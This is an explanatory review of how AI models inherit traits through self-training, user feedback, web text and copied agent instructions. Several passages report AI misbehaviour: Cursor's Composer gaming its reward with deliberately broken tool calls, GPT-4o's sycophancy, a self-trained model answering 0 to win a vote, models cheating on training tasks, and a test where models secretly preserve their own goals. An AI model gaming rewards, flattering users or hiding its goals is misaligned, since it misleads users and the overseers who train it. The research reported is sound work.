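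This is genetic drift, as *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) points out. In the standard model of drift, each generation is a random sample of n items from the last, and Gilestro shows that diversity, the probability that two random outputs differ, shrinks by the same factor of 1 − 1/n each generation. Real networks also have biases that can speed up or slow this loss. An image model in Gilestro's tests favoured its most common kinds of image and went from 30 kinds to one within 15 generations, faster than expected from drift alone. Some small sequence models collapsed more slowly than expected because they gave some probability to items that were not in their training data.

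Ordinary training settings can add to the loss of entropy, a measure of how evenly a language model spreads probability over possible next tokens. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), a model's entropy fell by 60% over four rounds of self-training when it trained on every answer twice and the sampling software excluded the least likely tokens. Entropy stayed flat when the model trained on each answer once and the software excluded no tokens.

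### Why does keeping the original data help?

Many experiments on model collapse throw away all earlier data in each round. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is unrealistic because developers normally add to their old data. They also found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, so two researchers can disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse.

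Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two practices. For a simple linear model, the expected error after n rounds is

replacing the data: c × n

accumulating the data: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

where c is the first model's error. After 10 rounds, the error is 10c if each round's data replaces the last and about 1.55c if the data accumulates. However many rounds follow, the second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The data added in round i makes up only 1/i of the total at that point, so its noise shifts the model by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

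Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on children's stories. The models' error rose when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Replacing the old stories with a growing synthetic set only slowed the rise, so the benefit of accumulation didn't come only from having more data. The result was weaker for models that generate faces. Their error still rose slowly as data accumulated, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

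Keeping even a small part of the original data can limit degradation. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on generated text alone, and Schaeffer and colleagues read the results as showing that its error levelled off at 12.5–50% above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the degradation was only minor.

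*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. It compares models trained on mixed data with ones trained on real data alone, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit. The two findings are compatible because a model can remain somewhat worse than one trained on real data without getting worse every round.

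Gilestro's formula suggests that the number of real examples matters more than their share. If each generation includes m real examples among a much larger number of synthetic ones, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of the original level. One real example per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity, and ten preserve 95%. Preserving a particular rare item takes far more real examples. If an item makes up one in 10,000 real examples, even 10,000 fresh real examples per generation have only a 63% chance of including it.

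Like the stored master that Eigen's model leaves out, the original data can restore only what it contains, not an improvement that arose later.

### Filtering as selection

Suppose a model produces answer x with probability p(x), and a filter keeps that answer with probability w(x). If the next model learns the surviving answers perfectly, then

new p(x) = p(x) × w(x) / (average w)

Selection changes the frequencies of types in a population in the same way, with w as fitness.

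Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, and the filter keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 27 correct and 21 wrong, so 27/48 ≈ 56% of the training data is correct. Each round triples the ratio of correct to wrong answers, so the correct share rises to 79% in the second round and 92% in the third.

Training can also lose correct answers. If a fraction m of them turn into wrong ones in each round, correct answers persist only if

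0.9 × (1 − m) > 0.3

which means that m must be below two thirds. This is Eigen's condition, with σ = 0.9/0.3 = 3 as the advantage of correct answers and 1 − m as their copying fidelity. His formula for the master's share also gives the long-run result:

| Correct answers lost per round | Correct after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 79% | 92% | 100% |
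| 10% | 51% | 68% | 78% | 85% |
| 50% | 28% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| 70% | 17% | 11% | 8% | 0% |

With a weaker filter, correct answers disappear at a much lower rate of loss. If the filter keeps 80% of wrong answers instead of 30%, losing more than about 11% of correct answers in each round of training is enough to eliminate them.

Even with perfect copying, selection eventually stops producing improvements. In each round, the average pass rate rises by the variance of the pass rate, w, divided by its mean. In the example, the average rises from 48% to 64% in the first round, but the gain shrinks as nearly all answers become correct.

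Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a similar result for image generators. Services such as Midjourney offer several images for each request, and the ones users pick can end up in later training data. If a model trains only on these images, round after round, its average reward rises to the highest level the first model could reach, and the variance in reward vanishes. Adding data from the original source in every round limits how far the model changes, but its average reward still ends up higher than it started.

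### Where do the gains level off?

STaR (2022) is an early example of repeatedly training a model on its own filtered outputs. The model writes out its reasoning for a set of problems, and the developer fine-tunes it on the reasoning that reached the right answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model can also learn from problems it failed if it is shown the answer and writes a plausible argument for it. ReST (2023) also alternates between generating outputs and training on the ones that score well.

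Later methods often use self-play, in which a model competes with an earlier version of itself or sets its own problems. In SPIN, one such method, the model learns to prefer reference answers to those of its previous version. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) applied this to writing spreadsheet formulas. On a test set unlike its training data, the model's accuracy rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over four rounds and then stayed at about 69%. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) ran a related method on Qwen3-4B for six rounds, and the model's average score levelled off after the third. The theory of SPIN predicts a ceiling, because a model that already matches the reference answers has nothing more to learn from them.

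A model that writes its own problems might avoid that ceiling. In R-Zero, one copy of the base model, the challenger, writes problems that another copy, the solver, can only just solve. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) built on R-Zero with Qwen3-8B, repeatedly training the challenger for 5 steps and then the solver for 10. The solver's accuracy on its training questions dropped sharply whenever it received new ones, because they were harder.

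These loops can also stall or collapse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that collapse is the default outcome unless the developer both controls which data enters training and ties the reward to something outside the model. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes the plateau in long runs to the challenger, which writes the training problems and learns to earn its reward without making them useful. Repetition is another cause, since *R-Diverse* (2026) found that questions with varied wording can keep testing the same underlying skill.

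Reinforcement learning filters answers continuously instead of in separate rounds. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on programming problems. The model solved 25% of problems on the first try before training, 81% after 50 steps, and almost none by step 200.

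That was a single run, but the same rise and fall appeared when Lin chained ten shorter runs of 20 steps each. With the basic algorithm, the final model solved 11.8% of problems on average. When each run started from the best version found in the previous one and stopped soon after its expected peak, the average was 22.2%, though from only three chains. An algorithm called GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same problem, reached 20.7% without these precautions, but still fell about 17 points from its peak within each run. Saving the best version helps only if the developer has a reliable test for identifying it.

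### What happens to diversity?

A model can get more answers right on the first try while solving fewer problems when given many tries. Researchers check for this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Its average pass@1 is 5% and its average pass@64 is about 96%. If training makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, average pass@1 rises to 50% and average pass@64 falls to 50%.

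Lin cites work from 2024 in which repeated training raised pass@1 but reduced the variety of answers and the model's ability to handle unfamiliar problems. The work called this trade-off "self-improvement reversal".

In theory, variety should shrink even among correct answers. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO as competition between different ways of solving a problem. Correct approaches displace wrong ones, but the correct one that was most common at the start also displaces the others. An elegant method that the model seldom uses can therefore disappear even though the filter always accepts it.

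How quickly vocabulary loses variety depends on the model. In *Break Step* (2026), each generation wrote 4,200 passages, a quality filter kept half, and the experimenters fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on those. Vocabulary lost variety fastest in two StableLM models and two others, and slowest in SmolLM2-1.7B. Because each generation started from the same base weights, the change could pass to the next only through the text.

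Developers can preserve some of this variety. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) asked a model to lay out a tree of possible approaches to a problem, then collected solutions from different branches. On very hard programming problems, training on these solutions more than tripled the base model's pass@8. Training on even 16 times as many ordinary samples barely helped.

Another approach is to divide the data among several models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) trained groups of 1 to 16 models on their own pooled outputs for ten rounds, keeping the total data fixed. A single model did best only at the start, when all the data was original. Four models gave the best average over the ten rounds, and the best number grew as the rounds continued. This resembles how competition preserved unusual models in the merging experiments,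 but here the benefit appeared without any selection.

### What if the filter is a flawed judge?

A filter makes two kinds of error. It rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones. Rad and colleagues found that the outcome in their model depends on the sign of

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and a noisier filter only slows this down. If J is zero, there is no selection, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on Python problems with errors added to the scores, its performance did switch from improving to declining near J = 0.

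However, this result assumes that copying loses nothing. If training loses a fraction m of correct answers per round, a positive J isn't enough. The acceptance rate for correct answers, multiplied by 1 − m, must still exceed the rate for wrong ones. For example, a filter that accepts 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones has a J of 0.1, but accuracy would fall if training lost 15% of correct answers per round, because 0.9 × 0.85 is only 0.765.

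An average can also hide a particular weakness in the filter. Suppose the filter in the earlier example always accepts one unusual kind of wrong answer, which initially makes up 1% of the model's output. Correct answers start out 30 times as common, but the filter keeps only 90% of them. The ratio of these wrong answers to correct ones therefore grows by about 11% per round, and the wrong answers outnumber the correct ones after 33 rounds. A developer who stopped after five rounds would see only improvement, because the share of correct answers rises through the sixth round before it starts to fall.

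In practice, weak tests are not always this harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families with real programming tests that accepted some wrong solutions. Wrong solutions did not become more common in any family, which is what the theory predicts when J is positive. But the tests' error rates vary between tasks, so the paper warns against judging a set of tests by its average.

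Without a reliable test, a model can grade its own answers. The simplest method is a majority vote: the model answers each question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 answers per question. Its accuracy on competition problems peaked at roughly double the original. On the largest set of training problems, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps and then fell, while a model trained on the true answers kept improving. After the collapse, the self-trained model gave nearly the same final answer to every question, which guaranteed a unanimous vote.

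*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model that correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Both answers received full reward because the model also answered 0 in all its other attempts at these questions.

With a majority vote, an answer's fitness depends on how common it is. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training drives the most likely answer to a probability of 1, whether or not it is right. If 40% of a model's answers are right, the vote favors the right answer when the wrong ones are scattered among many alternatives, but favors the mistake when the other 60% all make the same one. Voting therefore helps only where the model's most common answer is usually correct.

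A partial remedy is to make wrong answers less likely to agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) used a model's answers to one version of a question to judge its answers to a rephrased version. Voting accuracy stayed stable with this method but fell sharply with ordinary majority voting.

People can be flawed judges too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated someone deliberately picking bad images for an image generator's training data, and found that adding a limited amount of real data didn't undo the damage. Users' tastes may also change as they see more AI images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a loop can lock in whichever type of output led early, unless a large enough share of the training data comes from outside the loop.

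### Does this create new abilities or amplify old ones?

Filtering can't increase the frequency of an answer that never appears. In the selection formula, if p(x) is 0, it stays 0 whatever the value of w(x). This is the basis for the view that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, described in *Primitives and Paths* (2026). Trained models beat their base models when each had only a few attempts at a problem, but the base models often caught up when given many attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model solved only after training. Given up to 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all of them. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise found that, in a controlled setting, training mostly taught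 a model which of its existing strategies to use for each kind of problem.

Changing how a model's answer begins can bring out abilities that training seems to create. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites an experiment in which starting a Qwen3 model's answer with a word such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. Based on its own tests on hard competition problems, the paper attributes the gain from training to a few decisions that the base model would not make.

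But the evidence from repeated attempts has limits. The 29 school problems were fairly easy for the base model, which already solved them 23.5% of the time on a single try, so results on them are weak evidence about problems it almost never solves. With enough attempts, a model may also reach a right answer by luck or through faulty reasoning. *Primitives and Paths* cautions that pass@k is an imperfect measure of what a model can solve by reasoning.

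Other evidence suggests that improvements can accumulate. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% after training had seemed to plateau. The paper attributes this gain partly to modest improvements in reasoning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can acquire new abilities by practising small steps it can already do and then combining them.

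Repeated training could accumulate improvements because progress on easier problems can make harder ones solvable. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so a filter that checks only final answers will almost never find a correct solution to keep. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem 12% of the time, which gives the filter enough correct solutions to use for further training.

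Whether improvements accumulate depends on having problems of suitable difficulty. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that in standard training a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, and proposes a graded sequence of problems to get past that limit. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training mostly sharpens skills the model already has, but may produce new ones on problems just beyond its reach. It also cites evidence that distillation from a stronger teacher expands the range of problems a model can solve.

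The two sides partly disagree about what counts as new. A language model gives almost every possible text at least a tiny probability, so in a strict sense training only amplifies texts the model could already produce. By that standard, natural selection creates nothing new either, since each mutation has some chance of occurring before selection favours it. Improvements can accumulate if one round of training makes it feasible to find solutions that the previous model would almost never have found. The 20-step example shows how this can happen, provided that the model retains the earlier steps while it learns the later ones.

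## Do traces of deployed models reach their successors?

Traces of a model in public use can reach later models by two routes. Companies train new models on stored user conversations and ratings. People also publish text written by AI models or about how they behave, and developers later collect it from the web.

### What companies collect from users

A study of privacy policies, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), found that every developer it covered trained on users' chats by default, and that some offered no way to opt out. More recent terms appear in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and, for the coding assistant Copilot, GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026):

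| Company | When it may train on individuals' data | What the data can include | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unless the user opts out | ChatGPT conversations, coding tasks | Temporary chats; business accounts by default |
| Anthropic | If the user allows it | Chats, coding sessions, use of Claude in the Chrome browser | Incognito chats; commercial accounts |
| Google | If the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Prompts, answers, files, the model's "thinking steps" | Temporary chats |
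| GitHub | Unless the user opts out | Suggestions the user accepted or changed, nearby code, ratings | Business and Enterprise accounts |

Rating an answer can override these settings. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Google has a similar rule that covers the last 24 hours of a user's chats. The training data therefore probably overrepresents people who rate answers.

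The filters these companies describe mostly protect privacy. OpenAI reduces the amount of personal information in the data. Anthropic separates chats from the user's identity and filters or obscures sensitive details, according to its *How do you use personal data in model training?* These steps would not remove a model's own habits, such as a favourite phrase.

How the developer uses a stored conversation determines whether it passes on such habits. A developer who keeps only the users' questions passes on little of the old model. Training a new model to reproduce the old answers amounts to distillation from its predecessor. If the developer turns ratings into a reward, the new model learns what users like but may not come to resemble the model they rated. Google's human reviewers also suggest better responses, and a model trained on those learns from their corrections.

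GitHub reports that programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages after the company began training Copilot on Microsoft employees' use of the product. GitHub doesn't give the size of the increase.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, from live use as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

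1. Collect billions of tokens from users' work with the current version.
2. Convert users' reactions into rewards.
3. Adjust all of the model's weights accordingly.
4. Test the new version for lost abilities.
5. Release it if the results are good.

When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't state how many cycles these gains took.

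Each version of Cursor's model inherits strongly from the one before because it starts from that version's weights. Selection comes from users' reactions. Cursor tries to train each version only on data from that version, because older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Selection also favoured ways of avoiding penalties. Composer uses tools, for example to read files, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken commands as failures. It noticed the second problem while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

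Avoiding risky edits could even improve one of Cursor's measures, because the remaining edits are safer and more likely to stay in the code. At the fastest release rate, this behavior could carry over through more than 30 versions in a week.

### How user ratings helped make GPT-4o more flattering

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trained the model by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score its answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

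Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Changing only the weight of user ratings reverses which answer is favored.

Selection then continued among versions of the model. A small group of users tried the finished update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' reactions. Users thus favoured first flattering answers and then the flattering version, presumably without meaning to change how ChatGPT treated everyone else. OpenAI chose the reward signals and their weights, and made the final decision to release the update.

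In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But ratings were only part of the cause, as the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could fully reverse the update because it had kept the old weights.

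But restoring the weights doesn't erase the conversations and ratings from those few days. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept them out of later training.

### A habit that reappeared in a new model

The clearest example of a trait that recurred across one company's models is the frequent use of the word "goblin" by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and rose again with GPT-5.4. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so it used the word at about 78 times the rate of other responses.

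The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers written without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also found many of these words in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

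According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 was not a fine-tune or modification of an earlier model, so it probably didn't inherit the habit through copied weights. It could have learned the habit from earlier models' answers in its fine-tuning data, which would count as heredity. Or the same faulty reward could have produced the habit again, which would be the effect of a shared environment, since GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause. To separate the two, OpenAI would have to train the model with the old reward but without the goblin examples, or with the examples but without the old reward.

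The case is also weaker evidence about users' conversations than it may seem, because the reused answers that OpenAI describes came from training runs.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, could have picked up its predecessors' habits from several kinds of training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, interactions with users of ChatGPT and Codex, and text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI states that Astra isn't a fine-tune of an earlier model, so a family tree based only on weights would show it with no ancestors, even though three earlier models generated some of its training data.

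### How much of the web is AI-written?

By August 2026, about 24% of the web pages in Common Crawl contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated this share from 5.1 million pages collected since January 2019. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

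Programs that detect AI text make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag can differ from the share that are AI-written. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI pages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the true share of AI pages is p, it flags 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) of all pages. If it flags 23%, then p is 24%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with different error rates for different kinds of page. They estimated the false alarm rates partly from pages published before 2022, when there was little AI text.

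AI text is less common on central sites, meaning those that other important sites link to. It appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% in the least central group, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. A developer who favours well-known sites would collect less of it. The AI share of words is also lower than the 24% share of pages, because a page counts even if AI edited only part of it.

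Besides posing a risk of model collapse, AI-written text on the web can pass traits from deployed models to new ones. Many models wrote this text, usually without a label, and competing developers collect many of the same pages. If one model's favourite phrase spreads across the web, it can reach the next models from its own developer and from every rival. Like any dataset that everybody reuses, this text makes new models more like AI systems in general, so it contributes very little to heredity, in the sense of a model's particular resemblance to its own predecessors.

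### Do descriptions of AI change how models behave?

Web pages also contain a lot of writing about AI, from research papers to science fiction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this writing affects models trained on it. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, changing only the text about AI. For two versions, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

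They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it situations with two possible actions. In one, the model designs its successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The models chose the harmful action this often:

| Training text about AI | Questions matched by added documents | Questions with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
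| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect. The rate fell almost as much on questions that had no matching documents, so the effect didn't come only from rehearsing the test. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because a model that chose at random would score 50%, and the added documents made no difference to the unmatched questions.

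Part of the effect survived after all four models went through the same fine-tuning, which included safety examples. When prompted to behave well, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unaltered text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the one trained on unaltered text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

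These models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run of each kind. The results may not hold for larger models that carry out long tasks.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. Ordinary safety training fixed this in chat but not in agentic tasks. Adding documents that broke the link between cheating and being bad removed the wider misbehaviour. By contrast, Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI didn't stop narrowly harmful training from causing a similar spread of misbehaviour. The association a document teaches seems to matter more than whether it shows AI in a good light.

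This is strong evidence that writing about AI influences later models, but it isn't evidence of heredity. The documents described AI systems in general, and the test prompt didn't name a particular model. Some of the text that Tice and colleagues removed was about fictional machines such as HAL 9000, which can't be a model's ancestor.

Documents about named models might come closer to heredity. Researchers could write documents describing two models with different habits, train a new model on all of them, and tell it that it is the next version of one of the two. If it adopted that model's habits and not the other's, the documents would have passed on traits from a particular predecessor.

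### What the private data would show

Companies disclose the kinds of data they use but not how much of each. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, but not what share came from users or earlier models. Even 1% would be more than 100 billion tokens, and in Tice and colleagues' experiment 1% was enough to change behaviour.

The law requires little more disclosure. Under EU rules, developers must state whether they trained on user interactions and describe the products involved, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A California law also requires a summary of training data, but Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named specific datasets in its first summary.

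Outsiders can still test whether a company's new model resembles its own predecessor more than rivals' models of the same age. But a positive result wouldn't show the cause, because a company may also reuse its reward signals, hand-written examples and training methods. To isolate the effect of stored conversations, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the previous model's answers and one without, and publish the difference.

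## How well do prompts and instruction files survive repeated copying?

Developers can also pass on an AI system's behaviour without training a model, by copying the text the model reads before it starts work. Computers copy text exactly, so changes come from people who edit their copies and from models that rewrite them. People mostly leave a copy alone or add to it, while models tend to drop details and make different texts more alike.

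### Word-for-word copies

Coding agents read two common kinds of instructions. An instruction file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, covers one software project and might explain how to run its tests. A skill covers one kind of task, such as making slides, and the agent loads it only when a task seems to need it. Skills have no package manager, so developers reuse them by copying folders.

*GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) found 3.8 million skill files on GitHub in July 2026, nine months after Anthropic introduced the format. Of these, 50.5% were exact copies, leaving 1.88 million different texts. *SkillCenter* (2026) found 41 identical copies of Anthropic's skill for making and editing presentations across 35 repositories. But many copies of popular skills sit in collections, so the number of copies can greatly overstate how many people use a skill.

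In a marketplace for agent skills, near-copies are much more common than exact ones. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, compared 137,470 skills and found that 14.6% were exact duplicates, while 66.8% closely resembled at least one other skill. One copy of a skill for making animated GIFs differed from its source by a single line in about 17,000 characters. Someone else added about 2,700 characters to a spreadsheet skill and left the original 10,600 unchanged. Similarity alone doesn't prove copying, though, because two people can independently write similar instructions for the same task.

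*From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) traced 3,709 skills in software projects back to a public registry, and 70.3% were at least 99% similar to their source. This figure probably overstates copying fidelity, because the search matched skills by name and would miss renamed or heavily rewritten copies.

Instruction files pass between projects much less often. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found such files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular repositories. Only 1.0% of projects with these files had a near-duplicate of another owner's text, and 3.4% shared a paragraph with at least two other owners. The shared passages included a set of general guidelines for coding agents that appeared in 32 projects. Copying was more common in Cursor rules, an older format. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) found that 28.7% of lines in these files were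 duplicates, some from public template collections. Most instruction files therefore descend from earlier versions within the same project.

### What people add and drop

Gao and colleagues looked more closely at 2,462 copied skills for software engineering. About 53% never changed after adoption, and for 40% of these, the original author later updated the source. Another 689 skills had changed in both the copy and the source, and 62% of those had diverged instead of incorporating the source's changes. A copied skill thus usually stays faithful to the version that was copied and misses later improvements.

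People who changed a skill when they adopted it removed material almost as often as they added it, whereas people who maintained their own skills made about six additions for every removal. The only content that adopters often deleted was licences and authorship claims, which also tend to disappear when developers make derivatives of models. Rules about how the agent should deal with the user almost never changed, although 63% of the skills that Gao and colleagues analysed in detail had them.

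Edits to skills are often not neutral. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and last versions of 2,608 skills and found that a rule or procedure had changed in 55% of them. Prompts inside ordinary software also change for practical reasons, which makes such edits directed variation. In *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), 59.7% of the updates that altered a prompt added a feature to the program, and 18.9% fixed a bug.

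Most instruction files change too. Zarzycki found that 80% of AGENTS.md files and 68% of CLAUDE.md files were later edited at least once. When a project keeps several instruction files for different agents, the files can diverge. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared 386 pairs of matching sections and found that 16.1% gave different guidance. One project, Dawarich, told agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier in one file and with Biome, a rival tool, in the other.

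These files also grow. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions in the average file more than tripled. The chance that someone would delete an instruction halved about every 3.1 updates it stayed in the file.

Most instructions can survive indefinitely if their chance of deletion falls over successive updates. With a constant 5.8% chance of deletion at each update, only about 5% of instructions would survive 50 updates. If the chance starts at 5.8% but halves every 3.1 updates, about 74% survive indefinitely, which is close to Chakrabarti's estimate of 74.5%.

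According to Chakrabarti, people keep old instructions because they forget why they added them and don't dare to remove them. An experiment with AI models as editors supports this. After 51 rounds of edits, their prompts were 211% longer than necessary. When the editors could leave notes on the reason for each instruction, the prompts were 1.4% longer than necessary and worked equally well. An old instruction may therefore survive because nobody remembers its purpose, so its survival is poor evidence that it helps.

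Mass rewrites are the exception. About 67% of the instructions that disappeared did so in updates that each removed at least three quarters of a file, though some may have survived in different words. After these rewrites, the files grew again, faster than before.

### What a model changes when it rewrites a text

Researchers study rewriting with transmission chains, in which a model receives a text and an instruction, and its output becomes the next model's input. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 generations with six models and 20 starting texts. The instruction was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers measured each version's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was).

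They then fitted a straight line for each property:

final value = I + s × starting value

The slope s corresponds to b in the breeder's equation, but over 50 generations instead of one. If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text closer to the same value, I/(1 − s), called an attractor. The strength of the attraction is 1 − s. With I = 40 and s = 0.2, for example, texts that start at 0 and 100 are at 40 and 60 after 50 generations, and at 48 and 52 after 100, close to the attractor at 50.

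Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. The definition is fairly easy to meet, since even a slope of 0.95 would count, so the strength of attraction is more informative. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, and it was stronger for toxicity than for the other properties. The models also had different attractors. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them.

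In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article containing 26 marked details through 100 generations of Gemini 3.0 Flash, then repeated this 100 times. On average, 8.8 details (34%) survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 generations.

| Detail | Share that survived 100 generations |
|---|---|
| Place name | 100% |
| Name of organisation | 50% |
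| Dates | 35% |
| Result of a vote | 30% |
| Percentages, quotations, claims, hedges, durations | Under 25% |

Hedges such as "likely to increase" disappeared first, and half of them were gone after one generation. If the same happens to prompts, a rule might survive while its exceptions are lost. But the models in this experiment were told to share "the important parts", which encouraged cutting, and the article shrank to about 50 words. Models told to keep every rule would presumably lose less.

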